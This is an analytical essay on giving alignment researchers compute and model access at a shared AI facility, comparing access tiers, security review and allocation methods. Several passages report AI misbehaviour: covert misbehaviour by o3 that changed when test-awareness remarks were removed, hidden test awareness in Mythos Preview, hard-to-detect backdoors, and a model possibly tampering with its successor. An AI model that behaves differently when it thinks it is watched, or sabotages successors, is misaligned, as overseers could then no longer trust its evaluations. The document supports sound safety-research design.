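Suppose the reviewers choose well and award an alignment team a million accelerator-hours from the safety pool. The team wants to find out when in training a frontier model starts to deceive its testers. It needs copies of the model saved at different stages of training and a way to examine their internals. The award includes neither, and the review panel may have no power to grant them.

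### Why hours and permissions differ

Compute is a rival resource, which means that an hour used by one group is unavailable to others. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, cite this property in warning that a public facility will face difficult decisions about who gets its compute.

Model access is mostly a matter of permission. Letting one group study a model's internal states takes nothing away from other groups, so a facility could give 50 groups the same permission. But each permission adds some risk. If every group had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 percent with ten groups and about 40 percent with 50.

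Compute and model access therefore call for different decisions. A good proposal can fairly lose compute hours to a better one because there aren't enough for both, but that is no reason to deny it model access. Access should depend on whether the research is worth the risk it adds, and a ranking by scientific merit is little help in judging whether a team can keep a model safe.

Access to a model uses some resources that one group can take up only by leaving less for others. A model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes of chip memory just to load. Twenty groups would need 20 times that if each loaded its own copy, but they could avoid most of the extra memory by sharing one. Staff time for supervising visitors is harder to share.

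### What a team with chips can still lack

Most obviously, an award of compute does not give a team access to the newest model. *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) describes a service that lets scientists use dozens of open models on Argonne's supercomputers. The service doesn't help a team studying a behaviour that appears only in a more capable, closed model. Funding doesn't always secure access either. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could use only its Opus-class models, because the Fable models block professional biology queries that could also be used to cause harm.

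A team may be able to use a model but not to see or change what happens inside it. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI, worked with OpenAI on the model o3, whose written reasoning sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when the researchers removed those remarks, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent in another comparison when they inserted such remarks. A team that could only send prompts would have measured the 13.2 percent and had no way to discover that it was too low.

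Without the training data, a team often can't interpret its results. A model that passes a new honesty test may be honest, or it may have been trained on the test. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, found that missing information like this often keeps them from drawing conclusions. It also found that some had dropped whole research agendas, including work on behaviour that only the most capable systems show, because they couldn't get access to suitable models.

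Intermediate versions matter because some problems start long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught several recent incidents, which arose earlier in development. By release, a misaligned model might already have tampered with its successor during the company's internal use.

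In some of these cases, compute is hardly a constraint. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of compute, while training a leading model of 2022 cost between $9 million and $23 million. They recommended that America's public research resource offer access to trained models as well as chips, and expected that persuading developers to provide the models would be the biggest challenge. A shared frontier facility would have an advantage because it would train the models itself. Its charter could require every model trained on its chips to be open to approved safety research.

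### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of the model an outsider can see. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on one's own data). White-box access adds the full activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and gradients (which show how changes inside the model would affect its output).

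They combine these with information and time into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, versions saved during training, versions without safety training | Outline of training topics, system prompt, statements about internal tests; at least 20 working days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
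| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible next words, the responses of safety filters | Also how the company ran its own tests; at least 20 working days | Rarer behaviour, and abilities that further training brings out |
| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward any chosen objective, the filters themselves | Also detailed contents of the training data and full internal reports; more than 20 working days | Hidden behaviour that prompts miss |

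The step from AL1 to AL2 is larger than it may look. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who samples 1,000 answers will miss it 37 percent of the time, whereas one who can read the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. (Other wordings of the same answer need separate checks.)

AL3 lets evaluators look for things that don't appear in a model's output. Apollo reports that when Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview, the model's output mentioned 0.8 percent of the time that it might be in a test, but its internal states showed signs of such awareness 6.5 percent of the time. Extra information can't replace this access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, can be very hard to find with prompts alone, even for someone who has the whole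 training dataset.

The security risks rise with each level of access. A version without safety training could help a malicious visitor plan a cyberattack. Word probabilities can reveal the model's size and parts of its design, and tests of the safety filters produce a record of how to get past them. A visitor with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers, having outsiders work on site, logging what they do and closing their accounts after an agreed date.

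Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for today's companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model. But their access levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, which a few specialist organisations carry out. A shared facility might have 250 outside projects a year, many of them needing more than 20 days, so their judgement about AL2 may not apply there.

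Access also places demands on the people who receive it. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, even in conversations where both people know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation may see the model's output. METR checks the backgrounds of new staff, practises awkward questions with them, keeps a log of slips and has its security tested at least once a year. It also tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of private information. A university group of five could hardly do all this itself, so the facility should provide a secure environment for such groups. The limit on what researchers may say in public would be harder to remove.

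### Ten access programmes and one unanswered request

A team may also have an award that its own university won't let it use. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving AI access and being allowed to do the intended research with it.

Lavinda started with 15 programmes that offer AI models, credits or computing to academic and nonprofit researchers, and saved their public terms on September 19, 2026. Of the ten that met the criteria for inclusion, AI companies ran six, universities or a consortium ran three, and a public agency ran one. Of the other five, three had closed to applications and two didn't clearly cover AI. Two AI-assisted passes, each without access to the other's results, then coded each programme's terms on ten points.

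| Finding | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States who is eligible | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Doesn't state how long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Doesn't state who is liable for use or for added team members | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Doesn't establish a clear path from award to intended use | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both passes found only three hidden requirements for the applicant's institution across all ten programmes, although Lavinda had expected many. The programmes were clear about who could apply and much vaguer about what happened after an award.

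The last row is weaker than it seems because it combines confirmed, possible and unclear obstacles. Only one programme received a definite "yes" for an obstacle, and only in the first pass. Agreement between the two passes on this point was also poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For liability, kappa was 0.355. The finding on duration is much firmer because the two passes gave the same answer on whether each programme stated it.

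The second part of the study follows one award at an unnamed American university. Lavinda, the lead researcher on the award, had received a workspace with 25 seats and wanted supervised students to use it with public scientific data. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether the use was allowed and who could approve it. The system created a ticket, but the university hadn't replied after 18 days and still hadn't when the study appeared.

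This shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. Lavinda chose the case, took part in it and supplied the date of the request from memory or private records, since the saved screenshots don't show it. The university didn't refuse, and its silence may have had an ordinary cause. The ten programmes were mostly American, and their actual practice may be better than their public terms.

Lavinda's remedies would suit a shared facility well. Programmes would report how many awards lead to use, how long that takes and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. Universities would state who decides, what evidence that person needs, how long a response should take and how to appeal. A facility could require each applicant's institution to name the decision-maker in the proposal, so that a team would discover the problem before its hours started to run.

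### Routes that exist now

Most researchers outside the companies get what ordinary customers get, at a lower price. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which last 12 months and work on any of its public models. It reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to deliver the credits. Safety researchers who lose access because their tests look like misuse can appeal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which opened to research teams on November 23, 2026, gives an approved researcher three free seats for up to a year.

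Anthropic runs a free-credit programme for safety and alignment research, but its published 2025 terms exclude unreleased and experimental models. It also offers laboratories free standard seats and premium seats at $15 a month, according to its *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026). Anthropic says that researchers who win its larger AI for Science credits must take part in surveys and interviews. FedScoop reported in 2024 that OpenAI contributed up to $1 million in model credits to the NAIRR pilot for research on safety and the effects of AI on society, separately from the chips that others provided.

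These programmes help researchers study how released models behave, but they are of little use for the project described at the start of this section, which requires access to a model's internals and earlier versions.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, offers nearly the reverse. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator can examine and modify every step of a model's computation for free. NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says users can request others, including versions saved during training. All are open models whose weights anyone may download.

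Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how many people can share one model. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, such as recording the activations in one layer and setting some of them to zero. The software turns the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which applies it to a model already in memory and returns the results. A job may last a fraction of a second, and the next user's job runs on the same copy. NDIF is the closest existing precedent for the technical side of a shared facility, because it separates permission to study a model from the cost of hosting one.

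The same software could in principle serve closed models. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes it as a way to probe a large model without holding its weights. But the operator of a closed model would have to limit what the software sends back, because a visitor who collected enough of the model's internal data could learn things the operator wanted to protect.

Only evaluators who work directly with companies get access to the newest models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They could redact private information about themselves, and until they approved its release, they could withdraw without anyone outside knowing.

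Evaluators have gained more access since then. In September 2026 several company leaders called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR's researchers the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms of one of these agreements. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain the limits of their work.

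OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also finds that the agreements don't meet the pledge.

Unlike most alignment researchers, an embedded evaluator checks a company's models and safeguards, under terms it negotiates with the company. A doctoral student with a new method for detecting deception has no comparable route to those models, and peer-reviewed allocation would be most valuable if it created one.

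### A design with two keys

Some safes open only with two keys held by different people. A shared facility could require two approvals in the same way, one from peers who judge the merit of a project and one from a security body that judges access. Synchrotrons already keep scientific and hazard reviews apart. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, also propose tiers of security and access, so that open research can take place alongside sensitive work. The procedure might go as follows:

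1. The team names the lowest level of access that would answer its question and explains why the level below wouldn't.
2. Peers rank the project on the assumption that it will get this access.
3. The security body reviews only the projects that rank high enough to win hours. It sees the panel's grade, the people involved and the technical plan, and can approve, refuse or set conditions, such as working on site.
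4. It must decide within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days for prompts and 30 for full internals. If it misses the deadline, the case goes straight to appeal, and the team's hours wait.
5. A refusal has to state the risk in writing and explain why each available safeguard falls short. Details too sensitive for the applicant go into a separate annex.
6. The appeal panel consists of outsiders with security clearance, who can read the annex. They can order access inside the facility's secure environment, but they can't order it to let weights leave.

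The last rule limits the damage from mistakes by either body. The weights stay where they are even if the appeal panel is too trusting, and someone outside the operator can overrule an overly cautious security body on nearly everything else.

Scrutiny should depend on the depth of access to a model. Heim and Anderljung proposed stricter review for projects that use more compute, which makes sense when the worry is what a team might build. But a small project with access to a frontier model's activations may be a greater security risk than a large one that trains an open model from scratch.

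The facility also needs a default for doubtful cases. Apollo Research proposes parity, which would give outside evaluators access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that it's unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. A shared facility could extend parity to the access used for capability research. If its own engineers may edit a model's internal states to improve performance, a vetted safety team should be able to edit them to test for deception. Visitors are harder to supervise and dismiss than employees, so they should get the same tools but may face stricter conditions for using them.

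### When security is a reason and when it is an excuse

The case for letting a security body refuse access is strong. A wrong refusal delays a project, but the facility can correct it the next month, whereas it can't take back leaked weights. Visitors who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge between them, as Charnock and colleagues note. The operator usually knows better than a panel of academics how someone might attack its systems.

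Security is also a convenient excuse for refusing access, because much of the evidence for a refusal has to stay secret and the team can't easily answer it. The operator has a motive to refuse, since the research it least wants done may test its own claim that a model is safe. Three months of further questions would work as well as a refusal if the model were out of date by then.

METR's pilot offers some evidence of how this might work in practice. METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the report. But it also says that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions and how it designed the pilot, including the option of a silent exit. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR was this careful even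 though it takes no money from AI companies, and a safety group that expects to apply again next year would probably be no bolder.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for full editorial control and for openness about the access evaluators receive. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. Alignment researchers at a shared facility would need similar rights. Both they and the facility's reviewers should be free to say when the security body has removed something.

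The facility should also publish its refusals by level of access and type of project. Suppose 20 projects ask for access to a model's internals, and eight of them would test the facility's own safety claims. The security body refuses five of those eight and one of the other 12. Six refusals chosen at random would include five or more of the eight only about 2 percent of the time. The pattern might still be innocent, since projects that test safety claims may ask for more sensitive material. The appeal panel could check by reading the six annexes.

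## Speed, and ways to allocate without review panels

A team can win compute time and access to a model but get them too late. Slow review rounds work for telescopes because most targets change little between rounds. A galaxy that astronomers want to observe in October will look the same in July, but a frontier model may have a successor by then. The last premise is that peer review is fast enough for AI research and allocates compute better than a director, an executive or a market would.

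### 259 days at the Webb telescope

Proposals for Webb's Cycle 5 were due on October 15, 2025. The institute announced the results on March 13, 2026, and the observing year began on July 1, 259 days after the deadline. The dates in STScI's review schedule give this breakdown:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting proposals and briefing reviewers | October 15 to November 12 | 28 |
| Reading and preliminary grades | November 12 to January 9 | 58 |
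| Preparing the meetings | January 9 to February 2 | 24 |
| Panel and committee meetings | February 2 to 12 | 10 |
| Final recommendations and the director's decision | February 12 to March 13 | 29 |
| From the results to the start of observing | March 13 to July 1 | 110 |

The meetings took ten days. Reviewers spent far longer reading the proposals, which an official deciding alone would also have to do. The longest stage came after the decision. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz say it included technical checks, a search for duplicates of earlier observations, and budgets that teams had to submit by April 30. Webb can also see a given target only at certain times of year. A computing cluster doesn't have that constraint and could start most approved jobs within days, so an AI facility that copied the rest of Webb's round could finish in about 150 days.

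Growth adds to the cost of waiting. Assume that the facility's compute doubles every six months. This is roughly the pace that the forecasts cited by Epoch AI implied for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, though a public facility might well grow more slowly. An award with a fixed number of hours then shrinks as a share of the facility:

$$\frac{s}{s_0} = 2^{-t/182.5}$$

Here $s_0$ is the award's share on the day of the deadline and $s$ is its share $t$ days later. After 259 days, $s/s_0$ is 0.37. For example, a request for a million accelerator-hours is 1 percent of a month's supply when the facility supplies 100 million a month. By the start date, the facility supplies about 267 million a month, and the award is 0.37 percent of that. If compute doubled only once a year, the award would keep 61 percent of its original share.

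An award of a million accelerator-hours can still run the proposed experiment after the facility expands, but it becomes a smaller share of the facility's compute. This matters to teams that have to keep up with the size of frontier models, for instance to test whether a safety method still works when training uses several times as much compute. Such a team would do better with a percentage of the facility's accelerator-hours, such as 0.1 percent from July to December, because its hours would grow with the facility. The award should also guarantee a minimum number of hours in case new chips arrive late.

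Setting awards as shares doesn't help a team whose model is out of date, but Webb's Target of Opportunity rule might. Astronomers request time for an event that hasn't happened yet, and they use the time only if it does. STScI lists seven successful proposals of this kind in Cycle 5, out of 94. One reserves 13.9 hours in case an asteroid threatens Earth. An AI facility could likewise approve a test for deception before a model exists, then run it as soon as a new model reaches a stated level of capability.

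### Monthly rounds

The two Gemini telescopes, in Hawaii and Chile, run a monthly competition called Fast Turnaround alongside their regular rounds. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports that the program was designed to use distributed peer review because so many proposals were likely to need review each month.

Under Gemini Observatory's rules, proposals are due on the last day of the month. Each team then has two weeks to grade up to eight other proposals, and a team that doesn't finish is out of the round. Staff check whether the highly ranked proposals are feasible. The winners hear by the 21st and then have about ten days to prepare their observations. *August 2026 Fast Turnaround Call for Gemini* (Steinbring, 2026) gives a deadline of August 31 and says successful proposals will join the queue on October 1.

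Part of this speed comes from staff rejecting proposals with technical problems outright instead of fixing them. The team can correct the problem and apply again, which is a mild penalty when the next deadline is a month away, but at Webb they would have to wait a year. Gemini also keeps the competition small, at about 10 percent of the time on each telescope and no more than 20 hours per telescope each month.

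Projects don't have to be urgent. The benefit of a quick response is the least important of the four criteria, and the observatory suggests using the programme for pilot studies and speculative ideas as well as unexpected events. A similar programme would suit alignment research, where a team often can't plan a large experiment until it has seen the result of a small one.

The weakness is that a monthly round may have very few entrants. Suppose four reviewers give a proposal a 3 on Gemini's scale from 0 to 4, and a fifth, who is a rival, gives it a 0. The average falls from 3 to 2.4, and the team could easily lose its place. Gemini breaks ties with an average that leaves out the highest and lowest grades, which here would still be 3. An AI facility should probably use this average for the whole ranking. Gemini also adds outside reviewers when it receives fewer than seven proposals, and a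 safety round might need them every month.

Reviewers in a small pool often have to judge work outside their own field, and Gemini doesn't accept unfamiliarity as a reason to decline a review. LCO, a worldwide network of telescopes, used distributed review in 2023 and 2024, then switched to a committee for the first half of 2025.

A committee can also review proposals monthly. CHEOPS, a small European space telescope that studies planets around other stars, began doing this in July 2026. According to ESA's *CHEOPS Running Call*, astronomers may apply at any time, and the committee evaluates each month's proposals in the first weeks of the following month. Requests for more than 120 orbits have only two deadlines a year.

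CHEOPS also has a fast track for observations coordinated with Hubble or Webb. Teams may request up to 25 orbits, and their proposals go straight to a feasibility check without committee review. Presumably ESA sees little need for a second scientific review when another committee has already approved the main observation. An AI facility could do the same for small requests from teams that have just won a reviewed safety grant, as long as other teams still had a way to apply.

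| Route | Result after deadline | Start after deadline | Time available | Share kept if compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb Cycle 5 | 149 days | 259 days | about 8,000 hours a year | 37 percent |
| Gemini Fast Turnaround | up to 21 days | about 31 days | about 10 percent of each telescope | 89 percent |
| CHEOPS monthly call | a few weeks | ideally three months | guest observers get up to 30 percent | 71 percent |

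According to ESA's *Observing with CHEOPS*, guest observers get at most 30 percent of the telescope's time, and the mission's own science team gets the rest. These programmes and rapid access at synchrotrons show that peer review can be quick when requests are small, but not that it can be quick for an experiment that needs millions of accelerator-hours and a design review by several specialists.

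### Discretionary time and the Hubble Deep Field

A director who controls a reserve of time can award it without waiting for a deadline. The best-known use of such a reserve is the Hubble Deep Field. In 1995 Robert Williams, then director of STScI, had up to 10 percent of Hubble's time to award, and he wanted to use about 100 hours to photograph a patch of sky with nothing remarkable in it.

*When Hubble Stared at Nothing for 100 Hours* (Drake, 2015) reports that many colleagues thought this was a waste because they expected the distant galaxies to be too faint for Hubble to detect. Astronauts had only recently corrected the telescope's faulty optics, and another failure would have been embarrassing. The astronomer Robert Kirshner was among the sceptics. In Kavli IPMU's *Round Table Talk* (2016), Williams recalls that two "giants of astrophysics" tried to talk the institute out of it. Williams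 told Drake that the allocation committee would never have approved such a long and risky project, and that he had been prepared to resign if it failed.

Hubble took 342 exposures over ten days that December. The combined picture contained more than 3,000 galaxies, some about 12 billion years old. Many of the most distant had irregular shapes, evidence that galaxies had changed a great deal over time. The picture also led astronomers to raise their estimate of the number of galaxies in the universe fivefold, to 50 billion. The institute released the data to everyone within weeks, and by May 1997 astronomers at the Keck telescopes in Hawaii had measured redshifts, which indicate distance, for 122 of the galaxies. Kirshner later admitted that Williams had been right.

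Williams did consider other people's advice. His account in *The Hubble Deep Field* begins with discussions among the institute's scientists, who then consulted an outside committee. Most of its members wanted to observe fields already known to contain distant galaxies, while a few argued for a random one. After a day of debate, the majority still couldn't agree on which fields to choose, and the minority's idea won. The director's reserve let Williams act on expert advice without first getting most experts to agree.

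One famous success is weak evidence of how well directors choose on average, because discretionary programmes that find nothing rarely get written about. Williams also normally refused requests for reserve time from applicants the committee had rejected, saving it for new discoveries, new initiatives and urgent observations. In 1996 the physicist Saul Perlmutter asked for time to study distant supernovae after the committee had turned down a similar proposal, and Williams at first set the request aside. This research soon helped to show that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The same rule at an AI facility would help a safety team with a new idea, but not a team whose idea the panel had wrongly rejected.

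More recent directors have used discretionary time rather openly. STScI's director set aside about 500 hours of Webb time for an exoplanet programme. Astrobiology's *STScI Initiates a Concerted Search for Atmospheres Around M Dwarf Exoplanets* (2024) reports that the institute recruited outside advisers, let astronomers nominate themselves for the role, asked for comments on the target list and promised to publish its observing plans well before the next proposal deadline. Webb's users committee also monitors such decisions. Cowing's *JWST Users Committee Meeting* (2026) reports that the committee heard about changes to the policy on discretionary programmes in December 2025.

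None of this protects safety groups from a director who favours capability work. Ten percent of the compute in the plan by Juijn and colleagues would be about 280 million accelerator-hours a year, as much as 100 average INCITE awards on Frontier. A director under pressure to finish a model could put all of it into training, and advisers could object but not stop it. Hubble's director, by contrast, had no product to sell and benefited from the telescope's discoveries.

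An AI facility could give a separate safety director a reserve of, say, a tenth of the safety pool. The safety director should not report to the head of training, and the charter should bar the facility's general director from drawing on the reserve. A public list of every grant, with the reason and later the result, would make favouritism easier to see. The reserve would be most useful for tests that a panel considers unlikely to find anything but whose findings would matter a great deal.

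### Programme directors with their own budgets

Relying on a single safety director also leaves a team with nobody else to ask if it can't persuade that person. The American research agency ARPA (now DARPA), which funded the forerunner of the internet, divides funding decisions among programme directors, each with a budget and a problem to solve. Britain's newer Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, works similarly.

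Petropoulos and colleagues base their European institution on this model. A prospective programme director spends three months on probation, refining a programme idea and defending it to the institution's leaders and independent experts. The plan must cover strategy, resources, measures of success and dates for outside review. After that, the director may award grants, set challenges and choose partners with little interference, usually for five to seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if only about a tenth of programmes met their goals, provided the successes were large enough.

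Most of the scrutiny therefore comes before any individual request. Once the programme is running, its director could read an alignment team's two-page plan on Monday and assign chips by Friday. The director would also know the subject better than most members of a general panel.

Several independent directors could also protect unusual work. Suppose each of five experts has a 20 percent chance of liking a strange but promising proposal. If they sit on a panel and decide by majority vote, the proposal has about a 6 percent chance. If each has a separate budget and the team may ask all five, it has a 67 percent chance of at least one yes. Bad proposals would also have a better chance, so the facility would have to accept more failures. The advantage would shrink if the directors shared a school of thought.

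However, if the leadership wants faster models, it can hire programme directors who want the same or decline to renew a safety programme after its first review. The proposed 25 percent minimum for foundational programmes offers some protection, though it isn't reserved for safety research. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose an independent Mission Alignment Board to advise the member countries' representatives. A veto over the closure of safety programmes would make the board much more useful to safety groups.

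Long programmes also need budgets set as shares of total compute. If total compute doubled every six months, a programme with a fixed number of hours a year would have less than a thousandth of its original share after five years. There isn't much evidence yet on how well the newer agencies choose projects. ARIA dates only from 2023, and Petropoulos and colleagues think it is too early to judge the agency by its results.

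### How company leaders divide chips

AI companies mostly let their senior managers decide how to divide chips. OpenAI has said the most about how this works. In an interview that Business Insider reported in October 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said that Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, decided how to split chips between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share, and a small team reassigned chips as projects ended.

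By the end of that year, demand for products such as image generation was making it hard for OpenAI to invest in research, Brockman said in a company video described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarises a 2026 interview. By then OpenAI had only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that solves difficult problems for users, and it didn't have enough compute to support both fully. It had also moved compute away from its video generator, Sora.

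The people who decide how OpenAI allocates compute may have changed since 2025. The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* reports that several senior leaders left in 2026 and that Brockman now oversees consumer and business products and the major infrastructure projects. One person overseeing both can settle a dispute over chips quickly, but is also responsible for the products that compete with research for those chips.

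Letting research leaders allocate compute has advantages. They know about unpublished failed experiments and models that outsiders haven't seen. They can reassign chips within days when a result looks promising, without explaining a secret project to 20 reviewers. If they became convinced a model was dangerous, they could give a safety team half the cluster the same afternoon.

Managers could also take the compute back the next day, and the experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that a promised share wouldn't stop them. Neither of the two priorities named in the 2026 interview is safety research. Those two may not be everything the company protects, but when managers have too few chips even for their top-priority products, a project with no customers is in a weak position.

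### Trading on the Cassini spacecraft

In a market, researchers receive a budget and decide for themselves what to give up, rather than having a panel, director or manager decide for them.

NASA let instrument teams trade resources while it was building Cassini, the spacecraft it launched toward Saturn in 1997. Each team had limits on mass, electrical power, data rate and money, and some would inevitably need more of one than they had. Normally such a team would ask the project's managers for help, which gives every team a reason to exaggerate its needs. Cassini's teams instead received rights to fixed amounts of each resource and could trade them through a computerised system, as Wessen and Porter (1998) describe in *Market-Based Approaches for Controlling Space Mission Costs*.

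The system could combine offers from several teams. Suppose the camera team needs two kilograms and has spare power, the radar team needs power and has money left this year, and the dust-detector team needs money and has spare mass because its instrument is lighter than planned. No two of them can swap directly, but the system can pass the mass to the camera team, the power to the radar team and the money to the dust-detector team in a single deal.

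The Cassini teams completed 29 trades. The cost of the science instruments grew by less than 1 percent during development, and their total mass fell by 7 percent. That's a good result for a space mission, but there was no identical mission without an exchange to compare it with. Firm limits might have made the teams careful even without trading.

At an AI facility, an exchange could replace the supercomputer centres' practice of taking back unused hours. A team whose model arrives late could lend its autumn hours to a capability group and get hours back in the spring. The team could ask for extra hours if the capability group was in a hurry.

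### Google's compute auctions

Google tested a market for computing capacity in which its engineering teams used internal budgets to bid for long-term quotas of processors, memory and storage in different clusters. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment.

A team could bid for a bundle of resources, because processors in one cluster are of little use with memory in another. A computer then simulated an auction, starting with reserve prices that were higher in crowded clusters and raising the price of any resource for which demand exceeded supply. The auction stopped when the remaining bids fitted the available capacity, and every winner paid the same price for the same resource.

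Teams moved from crowded clusters to emptier ones, which was the main purpose. Some paid large premiums to stay where they were, apparently because moving their software would have been difficult. A manager who ordered everyone to move might never have learned which teams would find it hardest. An AI facility could similarly use prices to shift flexible safety experiments to older chips or quieter weeks.

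But an auction can't tell the facility how much safety research it should have. If everyone spends their whole budget at a single price, each group's hours are

$$h_i = H\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

where $H$ is the total number of hours for sale and $b_i$ is the group's budget. With 10 percent of the credits, safety groups get 10 percent of the hours, however important their work is. Whoever hands out the credits has already made the decision that matters most.

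Price changes can help or hurt safety groups that hold credits. Suppose they hold 100,000 credits and an hour normally costs one credit. In a quiet month at half price, they could buy 200,000 hours. If the price rises to four credits while capability groups are rushing to finish a model, they can afford only 25,000 hours, just when they may most want to test it. Cassini's method is safer for a weak group because each group starts with rights to the resource itself. A safety team with rights to 100,000 hours each quarter can refuse every offer and still run its experiment.

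A rich laboratory might buy safety hours from groups that are short of money, so the facility should let teams swap hours between months but not sell them for cash. It would also need to watch for collusion between bidders, since a market with only a few large users is easy to manipulate.

### Comparing the methods

The table describes each method as it would work with competent people and honest administration, which is fairly favourable to all of them. Most of the entries are judgements rather than measurements.

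| Method | Speed | Expertise | Independence from the operator | Resistance to gaming | Protection of unpopular work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly panels | Five to nine months | Broad, with discussion to correct mistakes | High if outsiders decide | Good, with rules on conflicts | Weak, because several people must agree |
| Monthly review by applicants | About a month | Uneven | High | Weak when few teams compete | Modest, with frequent chances to reapply |
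| Director's reserve | Days or weeks | Good with the right advisers | Low, unless the director is separate | Good against mass submission, weaker against lobbying | Strong if the director is convinced |
| Programme directors | Months to set up, then days | Deep in one subject | Depends on who appoints them | Fair, with outside checks | Strong if they hold different views |
| Company leaders | Hours or days | Best knowledge of unreleased models | None | Fair, since they know the teams | Depends on internal influence |
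| Market | As fast as teams can trade | Teams judge their own needs | High after budgets are set | Fair, if many teams take part | Strong for teams that have a budget |

Review panels are easiest to justify for large, expensive projects. When a team requests 50 million accelerator-hours, a few extra months of review may be worthwhile if a reviewer notices a missing control experiment. A panel's decision is also easier to defend to rejected applicants than a director's. Choosing randomly among nearly equal proposals could make panels fairer at the cutoff, but hardly any faster.

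Of the possible allocators, company leaders are the fastest and most knowledgeable but the least independent, so they should advise the people who divide the chips rather than divide them alone.

The other methods are more useful alongside a panel than in place of one. In a safety pool, yearly panels could allocate time to large projects and a monthly round could cover small ones, while a safety director kept a reserve for urgent or unpopular tests. Teams could then trade their hours across the year. If the pool held 700 million accelerator-hours, setting aside a tenth for the monthly round would provide nearly 6 million hours a month, enough for more than 100 experiments of 50,000 hours each.

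Peer review is therefore fast enough for some alignment research, but only if the facility doesn't copy Webb's calendar. It is probably better than the alternatives at judging large proposals. A director with a protected reserve of compute would do better with a test that has to start this week, or one that most experts consider pointless.
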